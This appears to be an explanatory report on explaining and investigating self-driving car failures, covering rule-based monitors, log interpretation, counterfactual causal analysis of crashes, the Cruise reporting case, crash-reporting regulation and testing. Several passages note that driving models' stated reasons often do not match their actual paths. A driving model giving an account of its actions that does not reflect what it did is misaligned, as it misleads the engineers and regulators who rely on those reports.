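The rules did worst on their own because they had to attempt every question. In the combined system they could abstain, and they improved the language model's results on every type of question they were allowed to answer. Hand-built knowledge is most useful here when it covers a narrow area and the program can detect questions outside that area. Gilpin's monitor could not abstain, because it judged anything it could not support to be unreasonable.

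These scores are weak evidence of how the system would perform on the road, because the researchers built the graphs from the dataset's human labels. In a real car, a detector would supply the facts, and even exact counting would miss a pedestrian it had labelled as a mailbox. Even with correct facts, the system got about one answer in five wrong. It took 15 seconds per question on average (the language model alone took 22), so it suits an engineer reviewing a recorded drive.

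Other hybrids divide the work differently. In Wei and AbdAlmageed's planner, for example, the language model writes the rules. Gilpin's group published another hybrid, ProSLM, in 2024. It combines a language model with Prolog to answer questions in specialised fields.

Rules could also check a driving model's stated reason against its path while the car is moving. NVIDIA's agreement score already makes this comparison in training, and NVIDIA suggests that developers compare the geometry of a path with the model's stated intention. In ADE's terms, the reason and the path would be two parts of the car whose outputs can conflict. If the stated reason describes a nudge to the left but the path goes right, the check can show that at least one of them is wrong without knowing how the network produced either. At the mismatch rate that Manalu and colleagues measured for Alpamayo-1.5, however, such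 a check would raise an alarm in more than half of the scenes where the stated reason specifies left or right.

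## How can the cause of a crash be reconstructed from the car's records?

If a driving model's stated reason had little effect on the car's path, it is poor evidence after a crash, and investigators have to find the cause in the car's records. Gilpin's earliest work on cars, published with B. Z. Yuan in 2017, was about explaining this kind of failure after the fact by interpreting a log with a model of how cars work. Newer methods rerun the crash in a simulator with something changed.

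### Turning a log into a story

The small computers that control a car's brakes, engine and other parts exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus. A log of these messages is far too detailed to read. The simulated car that Gilpin and Yuan used logged nine kinds of reading every 0.005 seconds, which adds up to more than 23,000 readings in 13 seconds of driving.

The program smooths the data and looks for moments when something changes, such as when the driver starts to brake. It uses these moments to mark out intervals of braking, accelerating or turning. It then compares the intervals using a scheme by the computer scientist James Allen, which lists every way two intervals can relate. For example, one can end before the other starts, overlap it or fall inside it. A search for braking during a turn finds an "interval of interest", which the program can then explain.

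The main example is a skid on a simulated motorway exit, in which the rear tyres lose their grip while the front tyres keep theirs. One log of such a skid comes down to 13 lines, including these:

| Seconds from first entry | Source | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | GPS | Heading 321°, 60.3 mph |
| 1.2 | Driver | Brake 0.35, steering 5.0 |
| 2.5 | GPS | Heading 354°, 52.1 mph |
| 4.6 | Driver | Brake 0.90, steering 9.3 |
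| 4.7 | Wheel monitor | Skid |
| 4.7 | GPS | Heading 28°, 0.0 mph |
| 7.6 | GPS | Heading 129°, 0.2 mph |
| 13.3 | Car | Stopped |

The order of events suggests that the driver braked hard in a turn and the car began to skid. But an investigator shouldn't trust every line of the records, because the recorded speed is zero just as the skid begins, yet the car turned another 100 degrees over the next three seconds.

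### From the log to the tyres

The order of events doesn't prove that one caused another, so Gilpin wrote two models of the car. The mechanical model covers the brakes, steering and engine. It describes each quantity only as increasing, decreasing, unchanged or unknown, and its rules state how a change in one quantity affects another. For instance, a tyre that loses pressure has a smaller radius, so it turns faster. Some rules work in only one direction. Braking slows the wheels, but slowing wheels don't prove that the driver braked, because the car may be going uphill.

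For each conclusion, the software records the rule and inputs that produced it. If an engineer asks about the hydraulic pressure in the brakes, the software reports that the pressure is increasing, lists the two inputs responsible and traces them to a change in the log.

These terms are too coarse to explain a skid. Sussman and Kagal, in *The Car Can Explain!*, describe the solution, a physics model that uses geometry to work out the forces on the wheels from the car's measured acceleration. For the skid, it reasons as follows:

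1. The force on the rear wheels is beyond the limit of the tyres' grip, so the rear wheels have lost traction.
2. The friction between the rear tyres and the road must therefore have decreased.
3. Friction depends on how hard the tyre and road press together, so that pressing force, called the normal force, must have decreased too.
4. This agrees with the accelerometers. The normal force decreased on every wheel except the right front.

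In an ordinary left turn, the same model finds that weight moves from the left wheels to the right ones, that the forces stay within the limit, and that the car is turning safely. (The result for the skid also fits a left turn, while the headings in the log swing to the right. Gilpin recorded four runs, so the two probably come from different ones.)

The explanation is readable and anyone can check its steps, but it leaves out why the rear tyres were pressing less hard on the road. Hard braking probably shifted the car's weight forward, and the log records the braking. But Gilpin didn't connect the mechanical model, which covers the brakes, to the physics model, which covers the tyre forces. She lists this as a limitation, along with the use of simulated data. Her results are worked examples, so they don't show how often the method gets the cause right.

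A more basic problem for self-driving cars is that the models describe the car's machinery and not the software that drives it. Uber's car in Tempe drove straight ahead on tyres that gripped, so investigators using a model of tyre forces would have found nothing wrong. They would need a similar model of the perception software, and nobody can write one for a neural network. Gilpin designed the reasonableness monitor for parts that can't be modelled this way.

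### When is something a cause?

Another approach is to treat the car as a black box and work out what would have happened if something had been different. The simplest version is the but-for test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. If a car stops for a cyclist and would otherwise have kept going, the cyclist caused the stop.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that wants to turn left at a T-junction but stops for two approaching vehicles. If either vehicle had been absent, the car would still have stopped for the other, so by the test neither vehicle caused the stop.

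Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, developed a definition that handles such cases. Their framework, actual causality, is about the causes of one particular event, such as this stop, rather than what generally makes cars stop. It describes the event with variables and equations. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the first and second vehicles are present, and let $S$ be 1 if the car stops:

$$S = \max(A, B)$$

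In the actual event, all three are 1. Roughly, $A = 1$ is a cause of $S = 1$ if three conditions hold:

- Both of them actually happened.
- There is some way of setting the other variables under which the outcome depends on $A$. This setting must not change the outcome by itself while $A$ keeps its actual value.
- The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary, such as the colour of the vehicle.

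The first vehicle can be tested by removing the second, which means setting $B = 0$. The car still stops, because $A = 1$. If $A$ is also set to 0, the car goes, so the first vehicle is a cause. The same argument works for the second. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a later version of the definition, in which another variable can be changed only if it is being tested as part of the cause. Under that version, the two vehicles together are the cause, and each is part of it.

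Causes can also matter to different degrees. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the degree of responsibility, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause alone. Each vehicle at the junction scores 1/2, because removing the other one makes the outcome depend on it alone. If someone wins an election 11–0, each voter scores 1/6. The degree measures causal influence and doesn't imply that anyone did wrong.

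Lusvarghi and colleagues instead add each vehicle alone to an empty junction and check whether the car's plan changes. This works for the two approaching vehicles but misses causes that only have an effect together. For example, if two parked vans block a road only when both are there, adding either one alone would not change the plan. A program has to test objects in combination to find such causes.

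### Rerunning a crash with fewer obstacles

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, test combinations in this way. Their simulated car has a lidar sensor and a neural network that steers it along a track with obstacles. When it crashes, they look for a "sufficient explanation", a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone, and from which nothing more can be removed. If $\text{hit}(X)$ is the obstacle the car hits when only the obstacles in $X$ are on the track, a set $E$ is a sufficient explanation when

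$$\text{hit}(E) = \text{hit}(\text{all}) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{hit}(E') \neq \text{hit}(\text{all}) \text{ for every smaller } E' \subset E$$

Earlier work had used such explanations for image classifiers, and Elimelech and colleagues had to make two changes for a moving car. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car observed, since an obstacle beyond the crash site can't have caused the crash. The rerun must also end in the same kind of crash, which here means hitting the same obstacle. Otherwise, a set of obstacles that made the car crash somewhere else could count as an explanation.

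The exhaustive algorithm reruns the simulation with every subset of the observed obstacles and returns the smallest subset that reproduces the crash. This guarantees the best answer, but the number of runs doubles with each additional obstacle.

The faster algorithm first removes random groups of obstacles, typically 200 times. When a removal changes the crash, the obstacles in that group get a responsibility score, which is higher for smaller groups. The algorithm then adds obstacles to an empty track in order of their scores until the crash happens again. The resulting set usually contains some irrelevant obstacles, so an optional last step searches within it for a smaller set.

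Elimelech and colleagues tested both algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. These are the median results, using 200 random removals:

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Fast search | Fast search with last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 obstacles, 64 runs | 5 obstacles, 205 runs | 2 obstacles, 237 runs |
| 9 | 2.5 obstacles, 192 runs | 6 obstacles, 206 runs | 2.5 obstacles, 342 runs |
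| 12 | 3 obstacles, 1,024 runs | 7 obstacles, 207 runs | 3 obstacles, 335 runs |
| 15 | 3 obstacles, 1,152 runs | 7.5 obstacles, 207 runs | 3 obstacles, 399 runs |

Without its last step, the fast search typically identified at least half the obstacles on the track as causes, and five out of six on the emptiest tracks, which isn't much help to an engineer. With that step, it matched the exhaustive search in every case and needed far fewer runs on the crowded tracks, but the exhaustive search needed fewer runs on tracks with six or nine obstacles. With only 100 random removals, the scores were less accurate, and the full fast search took 1,261 runs on the most crowded tracks, more than the exhaustive search.

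The tests were much simpler than real traffic. The obstacles never moved, and the shape of the track was fixed, so the explanation could never include a sharp bend. The method also identifies only which surroundings led to the crash. If the explanation is "obstacles 3, 5 and 6", an engineer knows what the network couldn't handle, but not what in the network made it steer that way.

### What would have prevented the crash?

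Reproducing a crash and preventing it can require different answers. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, show this with a car that hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 therefore changes nothing, because the other set is still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent this crash, although those two alone would not cause it. Yaacov and colleagues call such a set a "necessary explanation". (Removing obstacle 6 would obviously work too, but that isn't informative.)

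The definition requires only that the car no longer crashes in the same way, so it could still hit something else. Searching by responsibility again reduced the average number of runs, from 300 to 66 in one set of tests but only from 340 to 324 in another, which used a more realistic simulator.

Removing an obstacle is also a crude change, since moving it slightly might be enough to prevent the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an obstacle a higher score if a smaller movement prevents the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so the old method gave all five the top score of 1. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three obstacles with the highest scores were enough to reproduce the crash. This ranking reduced the number of runs needed to find an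 explanation.

### Changing the car's settings too

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for causes both on the road and in the car. An engineer can usually change only the car. In one case, a simulated car stops suddenly in a roundabout with a red truck ahead, and another car could hit it from behind. The car's software brakes whenever it estimates a probability above 0.1 that it needs to. Here the estimate is about 0.2, apparently because the truck looks a little like a red traffic light.

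ROCAS reruns the event to find the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the stop, which is removing the truck. It then leaves the truck in place and searches for the smallest change to the car's settings that prevents the stop. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 works, but raising the speed limit does not. The car must also behave as it originally did until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the program could prevent any crash by never letting the car move.

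Baidu's Apollo software has over 1,100 settings, too many to search blindly. ROCAS therefore compares the messages between the car's programs in the original run and in the run without an accident. It finds the program whose messages diverged first and searches only that program's settings.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, though three types account for 116 of them. They conclude that it can pinpoint the setting responsible for each accident. But a new value that prevents one accident may not be a good repair. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the car might fail to brake for a real red light that it can't see clearly, so engineers would have to test the new value on many other scenes.

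### What each method needs

The methods need different records, and only those that use a simulator can test their answers by changing something:

| | Gilpin's log method | Elimelech and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Brake, steering, wheel and acceleration readings | The track, the obstacles' positions and which ones the car observed | Positions of the car and other road users, and messages between the car's programs |
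| Model of the car | Hand-written rules for its mechanics and physics | A simulator that can run the car's controller, with no access to its inner workings | A simulator that can run the car's software, with access to its settings |
| Check by replay | None; the conclusion only has to fit the other readings | Remove obstacles and rerun | Change the surroundings or a setting and rerun |

Replaying the scene in a simulator is a much stronger test of an explanation than comparing it with the log, because a wrong explanation can also fit the logged readings. If the red truck was the cause, the car should drive on when the truck is removed from the simulation, and anyone with the simulator can check whether it does.

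However, the result applies to the simulated crash, which may differ from the real one. A simulated camera image differs from what the real camera recorded, and a neural network may be sensitive to the difference. Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the surroundings vary, but Feng and colleagues point out that two runs with the same setup may differ, so one changed rerun could avoid the crash by luck. Investigators should first repeat the unchanged crash several times to see how reliably it happens.

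Sometimes a replay isn't practical. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for autonomous heavy vehicles that uses only the recording of an incident. Such a system can be used on more incidents than one that needs a replay, but it can't test its hypotheses by rerunning the event. Gilpin's method has the same trade-off. It needs only ordinary vehicle readings, so it could in principle be used on a crash that nobody can simulate.

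### Why one crash can have several correct explanations

Some crashes have several explanations of the same kind, such as the two sets of obstacles that each lead to a collision with obstacle 6. If an algorithm returns only one of them, its answer is correct, but an engineer may wrongly assume there are no others.

Explanations can also be correct at different levels. The car in the roundabout stopped because of the red truck, and it also stopped because its braking threshold was too low. Both statements pass the but-for test, and they are compatible because one is about the road and the other is about the car. The skid can also be explained on at least two levels, by the driver's braking and by the loss of grip that probably followed from it. Halpern makes the same point about a road death, which a road engineer, a politician and a psychologist might each explain differently.

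The choice of level depends on which variables the investigator puts into the model. Halpern and Pearl define a cause only relative to a particular model, and two similar models can give opposite answers. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better.

The Tempe crash shows how much can depend on that choice. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) models it with variables for Uber, Volvo and the safety driver. In one version, nothing the driver does affects the car's path, so she is not a cause of the crash and can't be held accountable for it. But the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. Whether the driver could have taken control in time is a question of fact that the mathematics can't settle. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that, in court, a lawyer who blames an accident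 on faulty brakes must be able to justify the causal model behind that claim, and the other side needs to know what counts as a fair objection to it.

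## Why does accountability depend on explanations, and who can demand one?

Gilpin's thesis starts from how the legal system investigates bad behavior after the event, relying on witnesses' stories and an explanation from the accused. A self-driving car can do as much harm as a person, but it can't supply this kind of evidence without a lot of work by engineers. Gilpin therefore thinks that such cars will need to defend their actions and "testify in an adversarial proceeding". Courts test an account of a crash by letting the other side attack it, and Gilpin wants cars to be able to give accounts that survive this.

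### An account that an opponent can question

In ADE, the explanation synthesizer would be the witness, and a lawyer could question it by changing the facts in its argument tree. If the car relied on its lidar, for example, the lawyer could add the fact that it was raining, which makes lidar less reliable, and see whether the conclusion still holds. Gilpin later complained that nobody can correct a machine's explanation when it is wrong, whereas a person can correct or withdraw theirs. She also wants engineers to fix or switch off any part of the car that can't adequately explain its behaviour.

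One reply is that people can't explain their perceptions either. Gilpin agrees, and gives the example of someone who can't say how they recognised the smell of smoke in a building, but can say that they smelled it, knew there were people inside and told them to leave. By this standard, a car wouldn't have to explain why its network produced the label "pedestrian", only what it did with the label. Such an explanation would have covered much of what went wrong in Tempe, where the rules for discarding past positions and delaying the brakes mattered more than any single label.

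An opponent also needs access to the evidence. In her 2018 talk, Gilpin complained that researchers could not get crash data. Even the codes in a car's internal messages are secret and differ between models, so outsiders have to work them out by trial and error. She wanted companies to release the data and the software.

The talk shows how much the data matters. Using a video of the Tempe crash and a few basic facts, Gilpin estimated that the car could not have stopped in time, though she had not fully tested this. The car's records later showed that it had detected the pedestrian early enough to stop with gentle braking.

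### Four reasons to want an explanation

People want to know why a car crashed for different reasons, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a court. There are at least four purposes:

| Purpose | Who asks | What the explanation has to show | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The company's engineers | Which part or rule to change | The software discarded past positions when a label changed |
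| Prevention | Regulators and other companies | What could cause similar crashes elsewhere, including bad management | Uber did little about its operators' growing complacency |
| Compensation | Injured people, families and insurers | That the car caused the harm | The car hit and killed a pedestrian |
| Blame | Prosecutors, courts and the public | Who had a duty, what they knew and whether they failed in it | The operator was looking down, and Uber had chosen to delay braking |

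Repair needs the most technical detail, and the methods that rerun a crash with something changed suit it best. Compensation may need hardly any technical detail. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family within two weeks of the crash, long before the public knew what the software had computed.

Assigning blame requires facts about people that the car doesn't record. A log can show that the software suppressed braking for one second, but not who approved that delay or what they knew about its risks.

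These purposes can also conflict. People are less open with an investigator if their answers could later help someone sue or prosecute them. Partly for this reason, US law keeps the NTSB's final report on an accident out of civil suits for damages. Courts can still use the factual reports by NTSB investigators, so a jury may see the evidence but has to reach its own conclusion about the cause.

### What Cruise left out

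The clearest case of a misleading account involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that was mostly owned by General Motors. *Consent Order* (2024), an agreement between Cruise and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

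The U.S. Attorney's Office later explained in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) that the car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, so a monitor that checked only the plan would probably have accepted it.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part didn't play because of technical difficulties. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day, and then filed the legally required written report. The report was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's description ended when the car first stopped. A second report on 11 October had the same gap. Cruise did not describe the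 dragging in a report until 3 November.

So NHTSA had an accurate record of the crash before it had the misleading account. It found the omission by watching the video, according to its statement quoted by SFist (2024). To someone who had only the written report, the Cruise car would have looked almost blameless, because in that version another driver threw a pedestrian in front of the car, which braked, hit her and stopped.

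California's motor vehicle department took away Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. In a statement that Gilpin and Ilievski quote, it accused the company of having "misrepresented" safety information. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two federal penalties followed:

- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. For at least two years, it also had to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.
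- In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years, and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement.

Both penalties were for the reports, not for the crash. NHTSA's investigation of the driving system was separate, and the agreement did not close it. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four, which all covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

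### What companies have to tell the US regulator

Cruise had broken a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and covers both self-driving systems and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company may have to report a crash if such a system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through its end.

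The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. The company reports less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, mostly when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the car hit something. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

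The previous version gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day. Now they have to update a report only when they learn something new. Companies also no longer have to report a driver assistance crash if its only serious consequence was that a car needed towing. Consumer Reports criticised this change.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system and announces plans to replace it with a permanent regulation. NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would be too much work for companies. Leaving them out hurts prevention, since a near miss can expose the same error as a crash without anyone getting hurt.

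NHTSA's crash reporting order requires companies to describe a crash but not to explain it. A company doesn't have to investigate further after its first report, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the rules and data. In a September 2026 report from Atlanta, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo describes how a car hit the back of its robotaxi at a red light. The robotaxi was standing still, so its behaviour seems to need no further explanation.

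The other report is about a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* records that the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, and that one passenger said they had sought medical care. An engineer would want to know whether the car detected the pothole and, if so, why it didn't slow down, but Tesla's summary doesn't include either answer.

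Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the description confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. NHTSA still receives the full text, but the public sees it only if NHTSA rejects the request. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in two cases where a Tesla using driver assistance was standing still in a live traffic lane.

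### Investigations in 2026

NHTSA can demand more than the standing order requires by putting specific questions to any company. It did this with Tesla's Cybercab, a vehicle built as a robotaxi. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the Cybercabs already operating in Austin met federal safety standards. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as compliant, so the regulator often has to ask for the evidence afterwards.

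NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered them and maintained that the Cybercab complied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contained no information. The regulator could therefore assess Tesla's explanation, while passengers, researchers and other road users could not. Some secrecy may be justified, because detailed answers can reveal designs to competitors, but it also prevents anyone outside NHTSA from pointing out mistakes in the answers.

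NHTSA's inquiry into whether Waymo's recall stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses also tests an explanation of why they did so. An explanation used to guide a repair implies that fixing the supposed cause will stop the behaviour. If the cars keep passing stopped school buses, either the explanation was wrong or the repair was inadequate.

Regulators can also act on a pattern before anyone has explained it. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026), and left them to find the causes.

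### Recorders, inspectors and courts elsewhere

United Nations vehicle regulations, which the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries apply, focus on what a car must record. Regulation 160 covers event data recorders, which store readings such as speed and braking from the five seconds before a crash. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's supervision. Such a car must also record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre.

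These records can establish whether the human or the system was driving, which matters for blame, but they are much less useful for fixing the software. In Tempe, a five-second recorder would have started after the first detection, and it would have stored none of the labels or predicted paths that the NTSB used to reconstruct the software's mistakes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to appoint inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in order to identify and reduce risks. Like the NTSB, the inspectors do not establish blame or liability. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold it, with higher penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Much of this depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government scheduled the full scheme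 for the second half of 2027.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, and it comes closest to giving an injured person a right to an explanation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. As under the old rules, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. For a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, even that could be impossible without the company's records. The directive helps in several steps:

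1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. It can also take steps to protect trade secrets.
3. If the raw evidence would be hard to follow, the court can require the company to present it in an understandable form, provided that the cost and effort are reasonable.
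4. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

Disclosure may not be enough when the evidence is a neural network's parameters. The directive therefore allows a court to presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can challenge the presumption, but it will usually need a good explanation of what its car did.

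This gives companies a financial reason to build cars that can explain themselves, which the US reporting order does not do. An injured person in the US can also obtain a company's documents by suing it, but there is no equivalent of the EU presumption if the documents are unintelligible. How well the directive works will depend on how national courts interpret words such as "plausible" and "proportionate".

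### Can a company's own explanation be trusted?

The company that builds a self-driving car would also choose which parts a system like ADE monitors, write its rules and decide what to log, so Gilpin is too generous in describing the system's explanation as "an unbiased account of what happened and why". In her simulation of the Tempe crash, the diagnosis followed from how she had set up the simulation, presumably by an innocent mistake. A company facing a lawsuit would have a reason to make similar choices deliberately, for example by leaving out the part most likely to be at fault.

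Gilpin's own thesis supports this objection. In it, she warns that a system can produce a reasonable description of a decision even when the decision followed unreasonable rules. Driving models that write down their reasons already have this problem, since those reasons often don't match their paths.

Gilpin compares a car's explanation to testimony, which suggests a better standard. Courts check testimony against other evidence and let the other side question it, because witnesses may be biased, especially those with a stake in the result. A car's explanation should be tested the same way, so the other side needs the records behind it and, ideally, the means to rerun the crash.

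Regulators should probably demand explanations as well as records. The Cruise case gives some support for relying on records alone, because the video showed what the written reports had left out. But the video could only show that the car moved again, not that it had failed to detect the woman underneath it. Engineers needed to know that to prevent a repeat. Logs from inside the car can supply such facts, but somebody has to interpret them, and few injured people could pay an expert to do it.

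Raw data is not neutral either, because engineers decide in advance what the car will store. Still, a regulator that can get only the data or an explanation should take the data, because investigators can build a new explanation from good records years later but can't recover the records from an explanation. NHTSA should also want the recording before the company's account, as it did in the Cruise case, so that it can check the account as soon as it arrives.

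### Who was responsible for the death in Tempe?

Even a complete and honest explanation may not settle who should be held accountable for a crash. The Tempe crash is one of the best-explained self-driving car crashes, but the NTSB found that the operator, the pedestrian, Uber and the state of Arizona had all contributed to it.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

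The NTSB's findings partly support this result. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and watching the road was her job. But the same findings support a case against Uber. Its engineers had designed a car that would not brake fully in time, and the company relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving without making sure that she did. Someone can accept every technical finding in the report and still think Uber deserved more of the blame.

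That disagreement is about duties. The explanation shows that the pedestrian would probably have lived if the operator had been watching, or if the software had kept track of her movement. Deciding who had a duty to prevent her death, and whether their failure was a crime, requires legal and moral rules that are not in the car's logs.

Lawmakers can settle part of this in advance. Under Britain's Act, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives while the system is in control, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. That protection would not have covered Uber's operator, who was supervising a test vehicle. For cars the Act covers, a record of whether the system was in control could show whether the person in the seat can be prosecuted, even if nobody can yet explain why the car crashed.

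## How can an explanation serve as a test before a car is deployed?

A company that tests a self-driving car needs a rule or reference for deciding whether the car passed, which software engineers call a test oracle. The oracle for a program that sorts names is simple, because only one order is correct. But a car coming up behind a cyclist may be able to slow down, change lanes or wait for a gap, all acceptably. Nobody can list every acceptable action for every scene on an open road, so testers mostly check for clearly bad outcomes, such as a collision.

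Neural networks make testing harder. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) points out that engineers normally trace each test back to a written requirement, but a trained network has only its training data. If the data leave out a moderately rare case, nobody has specified what the car should do there. Testers also can't assume that a car that handles one scene will handle another that looks almost the same to them.

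A car can also do the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose it stops at a red light only because the car in front stopped. It passes the test, but it will drive through the next red light if it is first in line.

### What a reason adds to a test

In the talk abstract *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Gilpin proposes putting explanations in a feedback loop. Each test produces an action and an explanation. The explanation either shows that the car did the right thing or exposes a "stressor", a feature of the scene that engineers can modify and test again.

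The simplest test is to compare the car's stated reason with the scene. In a simulator, testers know what is on the road, so when a car reports stopping for a red light, they can check whether there was one. This would expose the network that swaps pedestrians and red lights the first time it stopped for a pedestrian with no red light present, because it would report a red light. Outcome tests in ordinary traffic can't catch this error.

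A reason also implies what the car should do when the scene changes. If the car stopped because the light was red, it should still stop when testers remove any car ahead of it, and it should go when they turn the light green and the road is clear. Testers can run these scenes without trusting the stated reason, which matters because the reasons that driving models generate often have little effect on their paths. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so testers don't need to know the right output for each one.

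### A truck full of traffic lights

Gilpin's main example for testing is a truck carrying traffic lights. A good explanation for driving on is that the lights are on top of the truck, unlit and moving at the same speed as the truck, so they don't control traffic. But a car that missed the lights would drive on too, so both cars would pass a test that checked only what they did.

In 2021, a Tesla Model 3 followed a truck carrying traffic lights at about 80 mph. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* reports that the car's screen showed a constant stream of traffic lights flying out of the truck and over the car. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car never seemed to brake hard for them. So its software had detected the lights and labelled them correctly, but did not identify them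 as cargo. The car may have kept driving because the lights were unlit.

That makes three candidate reasons. The follow-up scenes in this table are illustrations, and nobody has run them as tests. They assume a place where drivers must treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign.

| Scene | Recognised the lights as cargo | Missed the lights | Detected traffic lights but ignores unlit ones |
|---|---|---|---|
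| Original: unlit lights on a moving truck | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| The same truck, with one of the lights glowing red | Drive on | Drive on | Brake |
| The same lights on a pole at a junction, showing red | Stop | Drive on | Stop |
| The same lights on a pole at a junction, unlit | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |

All three reasons predict the same action in the original scene, so that scene can't separate them. If $a_r(s)$ is the action that reason $r$ predicts in scene $s$, a scene can separate reasons $r$ and $q$ only if

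$$a_r(s) \neq a_q(s)$$

Any two of the follow-up scenes can identify which of the three reasons is right. A single scene has only two possible results, so it can't distinguish all three. With $n$ candidate reasons, testers may need at least $\log_2 n$ such scenes.

Real test results would be harder to interpret than those in the table. For example, the car might have missed the lights on the truck only because they were lying on their sides. It would then detect upright lights on a pole and stop, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it had detected the ones on the truck. Testers can reduce this risk by changing one feature at a time, such as by first standing the lights upright on the truck.

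The real reason may also be missing from the table. For example, the Tesla's software might have ignored every traffic light on a motorway, lit or not. Tests can only rule out reasons that somebody has thought of. An explanation from the car helps even if it is unreliable, because it gives the testers another possible reason to check.

### Where would the strange scenes come from?

Tests like these need scenes that ordinary recordings rarely contain. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (2023), which Gilpin co-wrote, warns that object recognition software can be very accurate in testing and still fail on rare inputs with serious consequences. It proposes testing how well a perception system manages that risk.

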